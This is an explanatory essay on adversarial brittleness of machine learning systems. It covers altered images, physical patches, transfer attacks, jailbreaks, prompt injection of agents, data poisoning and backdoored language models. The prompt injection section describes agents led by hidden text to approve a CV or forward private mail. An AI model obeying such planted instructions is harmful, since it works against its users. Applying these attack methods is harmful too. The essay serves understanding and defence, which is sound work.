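# Adversarial brittleness of machine learning systems, and whether it declines as the technology matures

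## What is adversarial brittleness, and what would its decline look like?

Adversarial brittleness is the tendency of a machine learning system that does well on ordinary inputs to fail on inputs that an opponent has chosen. In a familiar example, an image-recognition program correctly labels a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After someone changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, the program labels the photograph guacamole with 99% confidence. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, gave these figures in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He granted that nobody is going to carry out this particular attack, but the example bothered him because any five-year-old can solve the problem, while his field had made very limited progress on it after ten years and more than nine thousand papers.

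Researchers disagree about whether adversarial brittleness declines as machine learning matures. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it comes from people using "brittle", "mature" and "decline" to mean different things.

### Classifiers, training and language models

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam and not spam. Modern image classifiers are mostly neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. During training, an algorithm called gradient descent runs examples through the network, computes a penalty (the "loss") for the gap between each output and the right answer, and repeatedly adjusts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The same procedure can be used to attack the network. As Carlini put it, "If you can train your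 model, you can attack your model." An attacker with a copy of the network can hold the parameters fixed and instead adjust an image's pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are also neural networks. They take in text and produce more, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train them to predict text across a vast body of writing (pre-training), then fine-tune them on a smaller, curated collection so that they answer helpfully and decline harmful requests. Because the output is free text, with no single correct label to change, attackers usually want either help that the developers trained the model to refuse, or control over a model that is reading a web page or an email for someone else.

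### What counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an input deliberately chosen or altered to make a model fail. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for images with almost invisible alterations, and later definitions generally kept the requirement that the change be small. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an altered input x′ as an adversarial example if the model gets it wrong and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the natural input, D is some measure of the difference between the two, and ε is a small limit. For images, D is often the largest change to any single pixel, and a typical limit is 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255.

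The limit on how much an input may change is meant to guarantee that the right answer stays the same, since a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. Other settings need different guarantees. Someone who disguises malware needs it to remain harmful, but does not care how much the file changes. Real attackers will make changes as large as the situation allows, and *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, calls it a misconception that adversarial examples must involve minimal changes.

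Robustness is the opposite of brittleness, and it can only be judged against a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows, may change and has the resources to do. The attacker may want any error at all or a particular one (a malware author gains nothing by getting a harmless program flagged). The attacker may know everything about the model, including its parameters (white-box access), or may only be able to send it inputs and see the outputs (black-box access). Nobody can test a claim of robustness without a threat model, because an attacker allowed to make any change could replace a photograph of a cat with one of guacamole and count the new label as a success. Carlini and colleagues borrow a rule from cryptography, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and to keep secret only something small and replaceable, like a key.

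This scheme fits language models poorly. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper sceptical of progress in the field, points out that a model should never produce certain harmful outputs, whatever the input. An attack therefore has no original input to stay close to, and researchers almost always let the attacker type anything.

People also call a system brittle when it fails without an attacker. Ordinary error occurs on inputs of the same sort as the training data. For example, one of the small networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits misread 1.64% of its test digits. Distribution shift occurs when the inputs a system receives in use differ from its training data, though nobody has arranged the difference. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a classifier trained on black-and-white pictures of cats and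 dogs. It will probably work on colour pictures, but it cannot label a fish if there were none in its training data.

The remedies differ too. A developer can collect more pictures, including some of fish, and expect both ordinary error and the damage from likely shifts to fall, but an opponent can examine the retrained model and search again for inputs that fool it.

### The average and the worst case

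The usual measure of a model f is the average of its loss L(f(x), y) over many inputs x, where y is the right answer. The adversarial measure is the average of max L(f(x′), y), where the maximum runs over every x′ that the threat model permits. A few hundred random inputs give a decent estimate of an average, but no random sample reliably contains the worst input. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure, so the tester will almost certainly conclude that the system never fails. The rarity gives little protection against an opponent, who does not sample at random.

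To measure how wide the gap can be, Szegedy and colleagues took the digit-reading network that had misread 1.64% of its test digits and distorted its training images, on which it made no mistakes. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, still caused no errors. With noise three times as strong, the network misread 5% of the images. Distortions computed to fool the network averaged only 0.058, but they made it misread every image. A classifier still got 51% of the digits right under much heavier random noise that made them hardly readable to a person.

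Their tentative explanation was that the failures occupy "pockets" so improbable that a test set almost never includes an image from one, yet so densely scattered that virtually every image is near one. They admitted that they did not know how common the pockets are. Whether or not this explanation is right, a good test score shows less than people had thought. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concluded that classifiers with excellent test results are not learning the true concepts behind the labels.

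If a capable opponent tries to make a system fail and cannot, the system is also unlikely to fail by chance. So even people who aren't worried about attackers, such as the builders of a self-driving car's vision system, have a reason to care about adversarial tests.

### From spam filters to deep networks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US standards agency NIST, traces early instances back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, but the continuous history starts with spam. Around 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and then Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen edits were enough to get a message past the linear classifiers in spam filters, which essentially add up a weight for each word. Spammers misspelt the words that counted against them and added innocent ones. By 2006 Barreno and colleagues were asking whether machine learning could be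 secure.

Many researchers then hoped that nonlinear classifiers, which include neural networks, would be more robust, and early evidence supported this. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files with the most aggressive evasion they could conceive. It worked on only 0.025% of the files, which they credited to the nonlinearity. According to Biggio and Roli, however, the attack was of a kind that suits linear classifiers. When they and their colleagues used a nonlinear classifier's own gradient to choose the changes to its input, the classifier failed too. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same method on PDF detectors and found them vulnerable.

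Szegedy and colleagues arrived at gradient-based attacks independently while studying what image networks had learned, not how secure they were. They looked for the smallest change that would flip an image's label, expecting a different background or shape, but the changes they found were almost imperceptible. Some of the altered images also fooled networks trained on entirely separate data, though much less reliably.

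### What "maturity" could mean

If maturity means accumulated research, the record so far is discouraging. The field is no longer young, and Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 references on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. Yet *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes robustness as an area with a great deal of attention and only modest progress. Rando and colleagues say that even the "toy" version of the problem, small changes to images, remains largely unsolved.

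Maturity could also mean that the models themselves get larger or more capable. There is no general reason to expect this to make them more robust, and Carlini and colleagues treat robustness as a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance". They had in mind classifiers that outperform people on ordinary images but whose accuracy an adversary can often reduce to the level of random guessing or lower. Rando and colleagues, however, report a prevalent view that newer language models are demonstrably harder to attack than their predecessors. They think this may well be true of typical attacks, but that robustness in the worst case has barely improved. It is also hard to tell why newer models would be harder to attack, because they are usually larger and better defended as well as more recent, and any of these differences could be responsible.

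A company can also spend money on filters, monitoring and staff who respond to new attacks, and leave the model itself as brittle as before. Rando and colleagues accept that such layers have clearly protected users, but worry that the layers also make a system too complicated and opaque for outsiders to test properly. Spending could therefore make products safer in a decade when research produces no robust model.

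In the most ambitious sense, maturity is an end state in which the technology is fully developed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has conjectured that if scientific and technological effort continues, people will eventually obtain every capability that the laws of physics allow; the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* traces the idea to several of his publications. If he is right and a robust image classifier is possible, someone will eventually build one, and human eyesight is some evidence that a much better classifier is possible. But the conjecture also covers attacks, so it does not settle whether fully developed defences would withstand fully developed attacks. Human eyesight can also be fooled. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) concerns images that mislead people who have only limited time to look.

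### What might decline

The strictest form of decline would be for the failures to stop existing. A failure exists if any permitted input produces it, whether or not anyone ever finds that input. Theorists often study whether such failures exist; a recent example is *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which concerns a standard design for image networks. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) objects that worst-case accuracy gives a model no credit for having fewer bad inputs around each image, so long as one remains. A defence that removed most of the bad inputs around every image but left at least one around each would score 0%, the same as no defence. Showing that none remain takes a proof, and Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine learning algorithms do not come with security proofs of the kind found in cryptography.

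How easily bad inputs can be found is a more forgiving standard, and for many purposes a more relevant one. A bad input that would take a skilled team a year to discover is a smaller problem than one an amateur can find in an afternoon. But the difficulty depends on the searcher's tools. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that adversarial examples may still exist when an attack fails to find them. The PDF detectors of 2013 looked safe for this reason. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) concludes that testing with a given attack is informative only to the extent that the attack would be expected to find failures if they exist.

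*Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (labsix, 2017) includes an adversarial picture of a cat that is labeled "tabby cat" again after a slight rotation. Some researchers had cited this kind of fragility to dismiss attacks in the physical world. In response, the labsix group used a search method that allowed for rotation, zoom and blur to 3D-print a turtle that the classifier classified as a rifle from every viewpoint.

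Harm is a separate matter, because it depends on what the system controls and who profits when it fails. The guacamole picture is a nearly perfect attack that hurts nobody. US federal prosecutors say that a New Jersey man wore wigs to get fake driver's licences past ID.me, a face recognition service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Vassilev and colleagues list this case among real-world evasion attacks, although it required no gradient descent. Harm can also stay level, or grow, while attacks become harder. Rando and colleagues warn that rare successes matter more as models become more capable. If a developer halves the share of attacks that succeed, but a new model doubles the damage each success can do, the expected harm stays the same.

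## Which adversarial weaknesses do current systems have?

An attacker can target a machine learning system through the objects in front of its camera, the requests its users type, the web pages and emails it reads, or the data it learns from. The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues gives these attacks standard names. It separates predictive systems, such as classifiers, from generative ones, such as chatbots, though some attacks apply to both.

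| What the attacker controls | NIST's name for the attack | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The input to a classifier | Evasion | A spammer, or someone posing as another person |
| Requests to a generative model | Direct prompting attack (includes jailbreaks) | The model's own user |
| Outside material that a generative model reads | Indirect prompt injection | A third party, such as the owner of a web page |
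| Part of the training data | Data poisoning | Anyone whose material ends up in the data |
| The model's parameters | Model poisoning | A supplier of ready-made models |

Vassilev and colleagues also sort attacks by aim. An attacker may want to make a system unusable, make it produce wrong results, or extract private information. Generative models added a fourth aim, misuse, in which someone gets past the developer's restrictions on the model. Much of the NIST scheme concerns privacy attacks that recover training data from a model, but these exploit what the model has memorised and are not a form of brittleness.

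### Altered images and objects

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, set out the search method behind the labsix group's 3D-printed turtle. They looked for a surface texture x′ that maximised

E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

where x is the object's normal texture, y is the wrong label they wanted, and t is a random combination of viewpoint, lighting and camera noise. The first term is high only if the classifier favours the wrong label under most conditions. The second penalises visible differences d between the altered object and the normal one, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

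They then took 100 photographs of the turtle from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled 82 of them "rifle", gave another wrong label to 16, and labelled only 2 correctly. The attack was less successful with a baseball textured to be classified as an espresso, with 59 photographs labelled "espresso" and 10 labelled correctly. They generally had to change an object's texture more to make it fool the classifier under a wider range of conditions.

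The other famous case is a real stop sign with black and white stickers on it. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports that the target classifier misread the sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames shot from a moving vehicle. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) replied that the attack did not fool standard object detectors. Unlike a classifier, which only has to name what is in a picture, a detector also has to find the sign in a street scene. Detectors are harder to fool because they consider many overlapping regions of different sizes, and the attack has to work in all of them. Other researchers later developed an attack for detectors, called ShapeShifter.

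Unlike these experiments, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested published attacks on the sign-reading systems of cars on sale. The tests covered four car models and 30 combinations of attack and target. The attacks failed in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

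A likely reason for most of the failures is that commercial systems keep a stop sign in memory once they have recognised it, even if the camera loses it as the car approaches. An attacker therefore has to prevent recognition during the whole approach, and succeeding in 84.8% of frames may not be enough. Most of the laboratory attacks did not carry over to commercial systems, but two of them did.

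Other research on driving also finds that an attack can succeed against a component without affecting the car, so a component's failure rate is a poor guide to what the car will do. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) reports that Wang and others found attacks that can make a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time and still have no effect on the complete system, which also tracks objects over time and plans a route. But Sato and others showed that patches on the road surface can make an automated lane-centring system steer out of its lane before a driver has time to react.

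Real attackers may not need anything as elaborate as the turtle. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which are fake web pages that steal passwords. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The phishers used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring the images, with no sign of gradient-based optimisation.

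### Transfer between models

The makers of commercial systems usually keep the parameters secret, so an attacker cannot compute gradients directly. One way around this is to send the system many inputs and work out from its answers which changes help to fool it. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries for an image classifier, but the owner may notice the queries or charge for them.

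The other way relies on transfer, the tendency of an attack found on one model to work on another. The attacker obtains or trains a substitute model for the same task, uses its gradients to find an attack, and tries that attack on the target. The attacker need not query the target beforehand. Researchers evaded the email protection of Proofpoint, a security company, by training an imitation of its model and applying what they learned from it.

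Researchers do not fully understand why this works. According to the explanation that Vassilev and colleagues report, models trained for the same task have similar boundaries between categories, so a change that pushes an image across a boundary in one model tends to do so in another. In support of this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and others found single patterns that cause errors when added to most images, and the patterns worked across different network designs. Demontis and others found that the target's inherent vulnerability and the substitute's complexity both affect how well an attack transfers.

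Transfer is not guaranteed, though, even between similar models. *Beyond Crash* (2026) tested a patch, developed on one driving model, against two variants with a somewhat different design. The patch kept a 100% score on one of the paper's two measures of success and did about as well on the other as when the attacker knew the target's parameters. All of these models used the same type of network to process images, which may have helped. But *UniAda* (2026) found only weak transfer between two closely related driving models for all three attack techniques it compared. The paper attributes this to such attacks tending to fit the internal structure of the model on which they were developed.

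So secrecy offers some protection, but it is unreliable because a defender cannot know in advance which attacks will transfer, and an attacker can develop several and needs only one to work. Many products also share a small number of underlying models. If a weakness in one of those models survives the changes that each company makes, an attacker who finds it can use it against every product built on that model.

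### Jailbreaks

Refusal training makes a language model less likely to use the harmful abilities it gained in pre-training, but does not necessarily remove them. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to provide harmful help despite this training.

Some jailbreaks are similar to the altered photographs that fool classifiers. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) mentions an experiment by Qi and others in which a single adversarial image made a chatbot that accepts pictures comply with a wide range of requests for toxic content. A universal jailbreak, which works across most harmful requests in a domain, is more serious than one that unlocks a single answer, because an attacker can ask follow-up questions without searching for a new attack each time and can share it with people who could never have found it themselves.

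In March 2025 Vassilev and colleagues wrote that recent findings suggested current models were still highly vulnerable, despite the growing number of defences. Many developers add a second model to check requests and answers, but attackers can target this filter too, and it may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors. If a developer has published a model's parameters, an attacker may not need a jailbreak, because a little further training can remove the model's refusals.

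### Prompt injection

An agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model, carries out the actions the model selects (such as opening a web page or sending an email), and includes the results in the model's next input. Some of that input comes from strangers. The Record reports a simple example from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in which a job applicant hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate, and the software follows the instruction instead of only assessing the text. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, but the NCSC and most news reports just call it prompt injection.

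The weakness arises because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the CV all reach the language model as one sequence of tokens. A developer can put markers around the CV to label it as data, but the markers are also tokens in that sequence. As an NCSC official put it in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, "there is only ever 'next token'". Training can make a model much more likely to give priority to the developer's instructions, but this is a learned tendency, like a classifier's tendency to label cats correctly, and an opponent can search for inputs on which it fails.

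Having the agent ignore every instruction it reads would not help either, because some of those instructions may be the task. For example, a user may ask it to follow the set-up guide on a web page or deal with the requests in an email.

Databases once had a similar flaw. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database code into a website form, and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that it never treats the text as code. Vassilev and colleagues point out the resemblance to prompt injection, but NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* warns against expecting the same fix. It argues that existing defences try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not inherently have one. The NCSC thinks that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and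 prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

The damage a prompt injection can do depends on what the system has permission to do. Researchers have demonstrated injections that make an email assistant forward private messages to an attacker, or that stop a chatbot from using its search tool. An email could also contain an injection that makes the assistant send copies of the email to everyone in the user's address book, so that it spreads like a computer worm.

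By 2026 prompt injection had moved beyond laboratory demonstrations. In August, Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for it. Legitimate companies have used it too. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud sent visiting AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company, which had done this to prevent abuse, said in December that it would stop.

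Researchers also keep finding new ways to inject instructions into AI agents. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July. The targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and the memory that agents keep. Constantin traces all four attacks to the same flaw. These reports show that injections are possible, but not how often an ordinary attempt succeeds.

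Training agents against more known attacks can make them more vulnerable. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on a larger number of injections left agents easier to hijack. Even a large set of successful attacks from a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, may consist mostly of small variations on one attack. A developer who counts attacks rather than kinds of attack can easily overestimate how much an agent has learned.

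### Data poisoning and hidden triggers

Poisoning happens while a model is being trained. In an early case in 2008, Nelson and others attacked a spam filter that learned from incoming mail. They sent it spam containing long runs of words common in legitimate messages. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block real mail, which could make it useless to its owner.

This sort of poisoning is fairly easy to notice because the model gets worse at its job, but a backdoor is harder to spot. In BadNets (2017), Gu and others added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a category of their choice. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that category, whatever else the image showed. The owner will probably not discover this by testing the model on ordinary images, since none of them contains the patch.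 Researchers later used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition.

Many methods try to find backdoors by inspecting the data or the trained model, and some work well against simple triggers. But Khaddaj and others showed that, without some assumption about the attack, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. A classifier learns to associate a patch with a category in the same way that it learns to associate whiskers with cats. Most of the defences that Vassilev and colleagues review were built for image classifiers and triggers with a fixed pattern, and some failed when other researchers tried them on malware detectors.

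Language models are a much larger target for poisoning because developers collect training text from all over the web. Some training sets are published as lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a listed domain and replace its contents before developers download them. A good defense against this attack is for the publisher to include a cryptographic fingerprint of each page, so that developers can reject any page that no longer matches. This doesn't catch material that was malicious from the start, which may be very difficult to find in a large collection.

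A backdoor in a language model can be a word or phrase that acts as a universal jailbreak for anyone who knows it. To plant one, an attacker may need to poison only a relatively small portion of the training data. Researchers have found that backdoors can survive both fine-tuning by a later user and additional safety training, which is a further risk for companies that build on someone else's model.

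### Models that read images and steer robots

Developers increasingly combine vision and language in one model, which exposes it to attacks on both. Burbano and colleagues studied drones and vehicles in which such a model interprets the camera's view and writes the next command in words. Because these models can read, an attacker can give them orders by holding up a sign. An ordinary vision system would not have this weakness, because it does not interpret the words on a sign.

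Holding up a sign did not always work, so the researchers used a search to find more effective signs. In simulation, their signs succeeded in up to 95.5% of attempts against a system that tracks objects from the air, 81.8% against a driving model and 72.8% against a drone making an emergency landing. On a real robotic vehicle, the best result was at least 87%. The attackers did not know the models' parameters, but they knew the task and the developer's instructions to the model. Burbano and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that such details often appear in product documentation or leak.

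Other attacks on robots use visual patterns instead of words. They target vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a spoken or written task and directly produce the movements of a robot arm. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, designed a patterned ball with a radius of 3 centimetres. Placing it in the workspace cut the average success rate of two such models by 31.2% to 39.9% across 13 simulated tasks. They found the pattern using only the models' outputs, in about a week on one graphics processor. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports that a printed patch 18 centimetres wide reduced a real arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials of each task under each condition.

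Some of this damage may be ordinary distribution shift, since an unfamiliar object on the table can also make a robot fail. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) controls for this by also testing an ordinary patch. The robot model failed 23.5% of the time with no patch in view and 39.5% of the time with the ordinary patch. With a patch designed to fool it, the model failed 100% of the time when the attackers knew its internals and 86.0% of the time when they did not. An earlier method that also worked without the internals produced a failure rate 43.7 points lower, barely above the rate for the ordinary patch.

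The traffic-sign results are a reason to be careful about assuming that commercial robots would fail as often as these research models. But a robot arm that runs directly on one model's output has nothing like the car's memory for signs, unless somebody adds it.

### What the weaknesses share and where they differ

In all of these cases the attacker uses a channel that the system needs to be useful. A car has to look at the road and an agent has to read web pages, so the owner cannot close the channel. The owner also has no complete list of inputs to refuse, because the system learned its behaviour from examples rather than from written rules.

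Prompt injection, jailbreaks and backdoors harm different people, so the incentives to fix them differ. Prompt injection usually harms the user, who then has good reason to complain or switch to another product. A jailbreak gives the user what they asked for and any harm falls on other people, so the developer has to find out about it by means other than user complaints. The victim of a backdoor may not learn of it until someone uses the trigger.

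The skill required also varies widely. It took a research group to make the turtle, but anyone can hide a sentence in a CV, and copying someone else's jailbreak takes no skill. Physical attacks have to work despite changes in weather, distance and movement, while a text attack reaches the system exactly as the attacker wrote it.

Finally, the rest of the system can reduce or amplify the effects of the model's errors. A car that stores the signs it has detected can ignore a few misread frames. An agent with access to email and files can turn one misread sentence into a series of actions, each of which supplies part of the input for the next.

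## What makes machine learning systems brittle?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for adversarial brittleness, and more than one can be true at once. Depending on the explanation, reducing brittleness might require changing the design of the networks, the data, or the training method.

### Many small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued that deep networks fail because they behave too much like a simple weighted sum. Researchers had earlier guessed that the cause was the networks' extreme complexity.

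Consider a classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three for each pixel. Suppose that every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and that an attacker may change each value by 4/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, which most people would not notice. If the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one, all the changes push the total the same way, and it shifts by

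150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 23.6

If the attacker raises or lowers each value at random, most of the changes cancel out. The typical shift then grows only with the square root of the number of values:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 0.06

Both altered photographs differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel, but one changes the total 388 times as much as the other. If the classifier converts totals into probabilities with a logistic function, as is usual, a shift of 23.6 can lower the probability of "cat" from above 99.999% to below 0.001%, while a shift of 0.06 would raise a probability of 50% to 51.5%.

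In general, the largest shift is εmn, where ε is the limit on each change, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. The shift can be very large in a big image even though each change is small. This accounts for the gap between random and computed distortions in Szegedy and colleagues' digit experiments. As this formula implies, even very simple classifiers are brittle. Under this attack, the error rate of a weighted sum trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. The changes were visible but left the digits readable.

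Designers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train, although a whole network is not a weighted sum. To test whether this near-linearity was enough to make networks fail, the paper treated a deep network as linear around each image and changed every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction raised the loss. This single step made the network misread 89.4% of digits. The network also kept giving wrong answers over a wide range of step sizes, which does not fit the idea that failures occur only in tiny, scattered pockets.

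The strict version of the linear explanation is wrong, however. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its altered copy fell in different regions, contrary to what the explanation assumes, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. But the small changes can still add up without perfect linearity, as long as most of them keep pushing the same way as the image crosses from one region to the next. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that one gradient step can flip the output of a network whose weights are random. Such a network has learned nothing, so patterns in the training data cannot be the only cause of the sensitivity.

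### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute much of this brittleness to the data. They define a feature as any function f(x) that measures a property of an input, such as how furry an animal looks. With two categories labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning it tends to indicate the right label. It is robust if that average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not a person could see it.

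To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, the researchers took the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, and gave each one a new label at random. They then altered each image slightly so that an existing network assigned it the new label. To a person, the pictures still looked ordinary, but most had the wrong label, such as a dog marked "cat". The researchers trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal ones with the correct labels.

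The new network scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally. It should have scored about 10%, which is chance, if the alterations had been meaningless quirks of the first network. Only the alteration connected the dog to the label "cat", so the alterations must have contained something that also occurs in real cats.

The alterations might have added a faint trace of a visible cat, and another researcher, Gabriel Goh, found that such traces could account for a small part of the score. To address this possibility, Ilyas and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment in which they relabelled each category as a fixed other one, so that all dogs, for example, became "horse". A network that learned from the visible animals would get nearly every normal picture wrong, but the new network scored 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are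 Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

These results suggest that the flaw lies partly in the data. The network does what its developers trained it to do, and its errors are failures only by a human standard of which images are alike. Some of its accuracy on ordinary images may come from the same features that an attacker exploits.

It is less clear how much of the flaw lies in the data. Ilyas and colleagues also made a "robustified" dataset, which kept mainly the features used by a network that already resisted attack, and reported that a network trained normally on it had good accuracy under attack. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the new network got 42.2% of images right under changes of up to 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a normal network. At the more usual limit of 8/255, it got only 2.0% right, while adversarial training, which trains a network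 on attacked images, reached 61.6%. They found that the new network had gone back to using non-robust features, probably because robust features are partly built out of them. Cleaning the data is therefore not enough, since a network can process clean data in a brittle way.

It is also unclear how alien these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful in the way natural features are. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

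### What training leaves undetermined

Training optimizes a network's average performance on the training examples. Nearly every possible arrangement of 150,528 pixel values looks like static, and the network's outputs on those images don't affect the loss. Many different networks could fit the examples equally well but give different outputs on other inputs. This problem is known as underspecification and is the subject of D'Amour, Heller and colleagues' *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020).

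A simple case shows how this can produce adversarial examples. Suppose all training images lie in a flat, low-dimensional slice of the space of possible images. In plain gradient descent, every adjustment to the first layer's weights is a combination of training images, so it lies in the slice too. The part of those weights perpendicular to the slice therefore keeps its random starting value. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that in small networks trained this way, every image in the slice has an adversarial example just outside the slice.

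Real networks seem to have a lot of this unclaimed space. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it as, for example, a cat with more than 90% confidence. The results still looked like noise. By one measure, these "cats" varied in about 3,060 independent directions, out of a possible 3,072 for a small colour image, while real pictures of one category varied in about 10 (or 20 by another measure). If the region a network classifies as "cat" is this large, every picture of a dog is close to it.

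Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions resisted attacks better. But even the most robust networks had regions of about 250 dimensions, and only a few of their computed images looked like the right animal. It is unclear whether high dimension causes brittleness. It may be partly a symptom, because each search stopped as soon as the network was confident, and if a network's output is easy to change, the search will stop while the image is still mostly noise.

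Attacks that fool one network often fool others, and the networks tend to give the same wrong answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a deep network and a simple linear one gave the same wrong label for 84.6% of the attacked digits that both misclassified. This suggests that chance alone does not determine how networks behave away from their training data. If it did, two networks with different random starting values should fail on different inputs.

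One explanation is that training favours brittle networks even when robust ones would also fit the data. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) shows this for two-layer networks under standard training. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) adds that, for data in well-separated clusters, the same tendency that makes a network accurate on new examples also makes it brittle. Networks trained this way would share this tendency, so one would expect them to fail in similar ways. The proofs apply only to simple cases, and the 2022 paper does not cover deeper networks.

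In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Pixel changes that fooled one classifier usually fooled the others about as often, though the experiment allowed larger changes than most such experiments do. Changes made directly to one classifier's internal values fooled that classifier just as well but rarely fooled the others. So the classifiers had learned similar rules for labeling images but stored them differently.

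Some failures do seem to arise by chance. Crawford and colleagues tried each successful attack on four retrained copies of the target. With changes of at most 1/255, 64.3% of the attacks barely affected the copies' answers, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255. Against attacks designed not to transfer, a random crop, rotation or colour shift restored the right label 85.7% of the time. When the researchers trained new networks on such attacks, as in the relabelling experiment, the networks did about as badly as random guessing. There therefore seem to be at least two weaknesses: quirks of a single network, which the smallest changes can exploit, and patterns shared between networks, which slightly larger changes exploit.

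### Finding flaws by search

None of these explanations lets a developer look at a network's weights and list the inputs it will fail on. Developers have to search for flaws, much as attackers do. This leads to a separate argument for pessimism, that people cannot reliably fix what they do not understand.

Developers of ordinary software can usually trace a bug to particular lines, see why those lines are wrong and change them without touching the rest. A neural network has no line of code that defines a cat. A developer who finds a failure can retrain the network on it, but this adjusts a very large number of weights at once, so the developer has to search again for failures on similar inputs and for new ones caused by the retraining.

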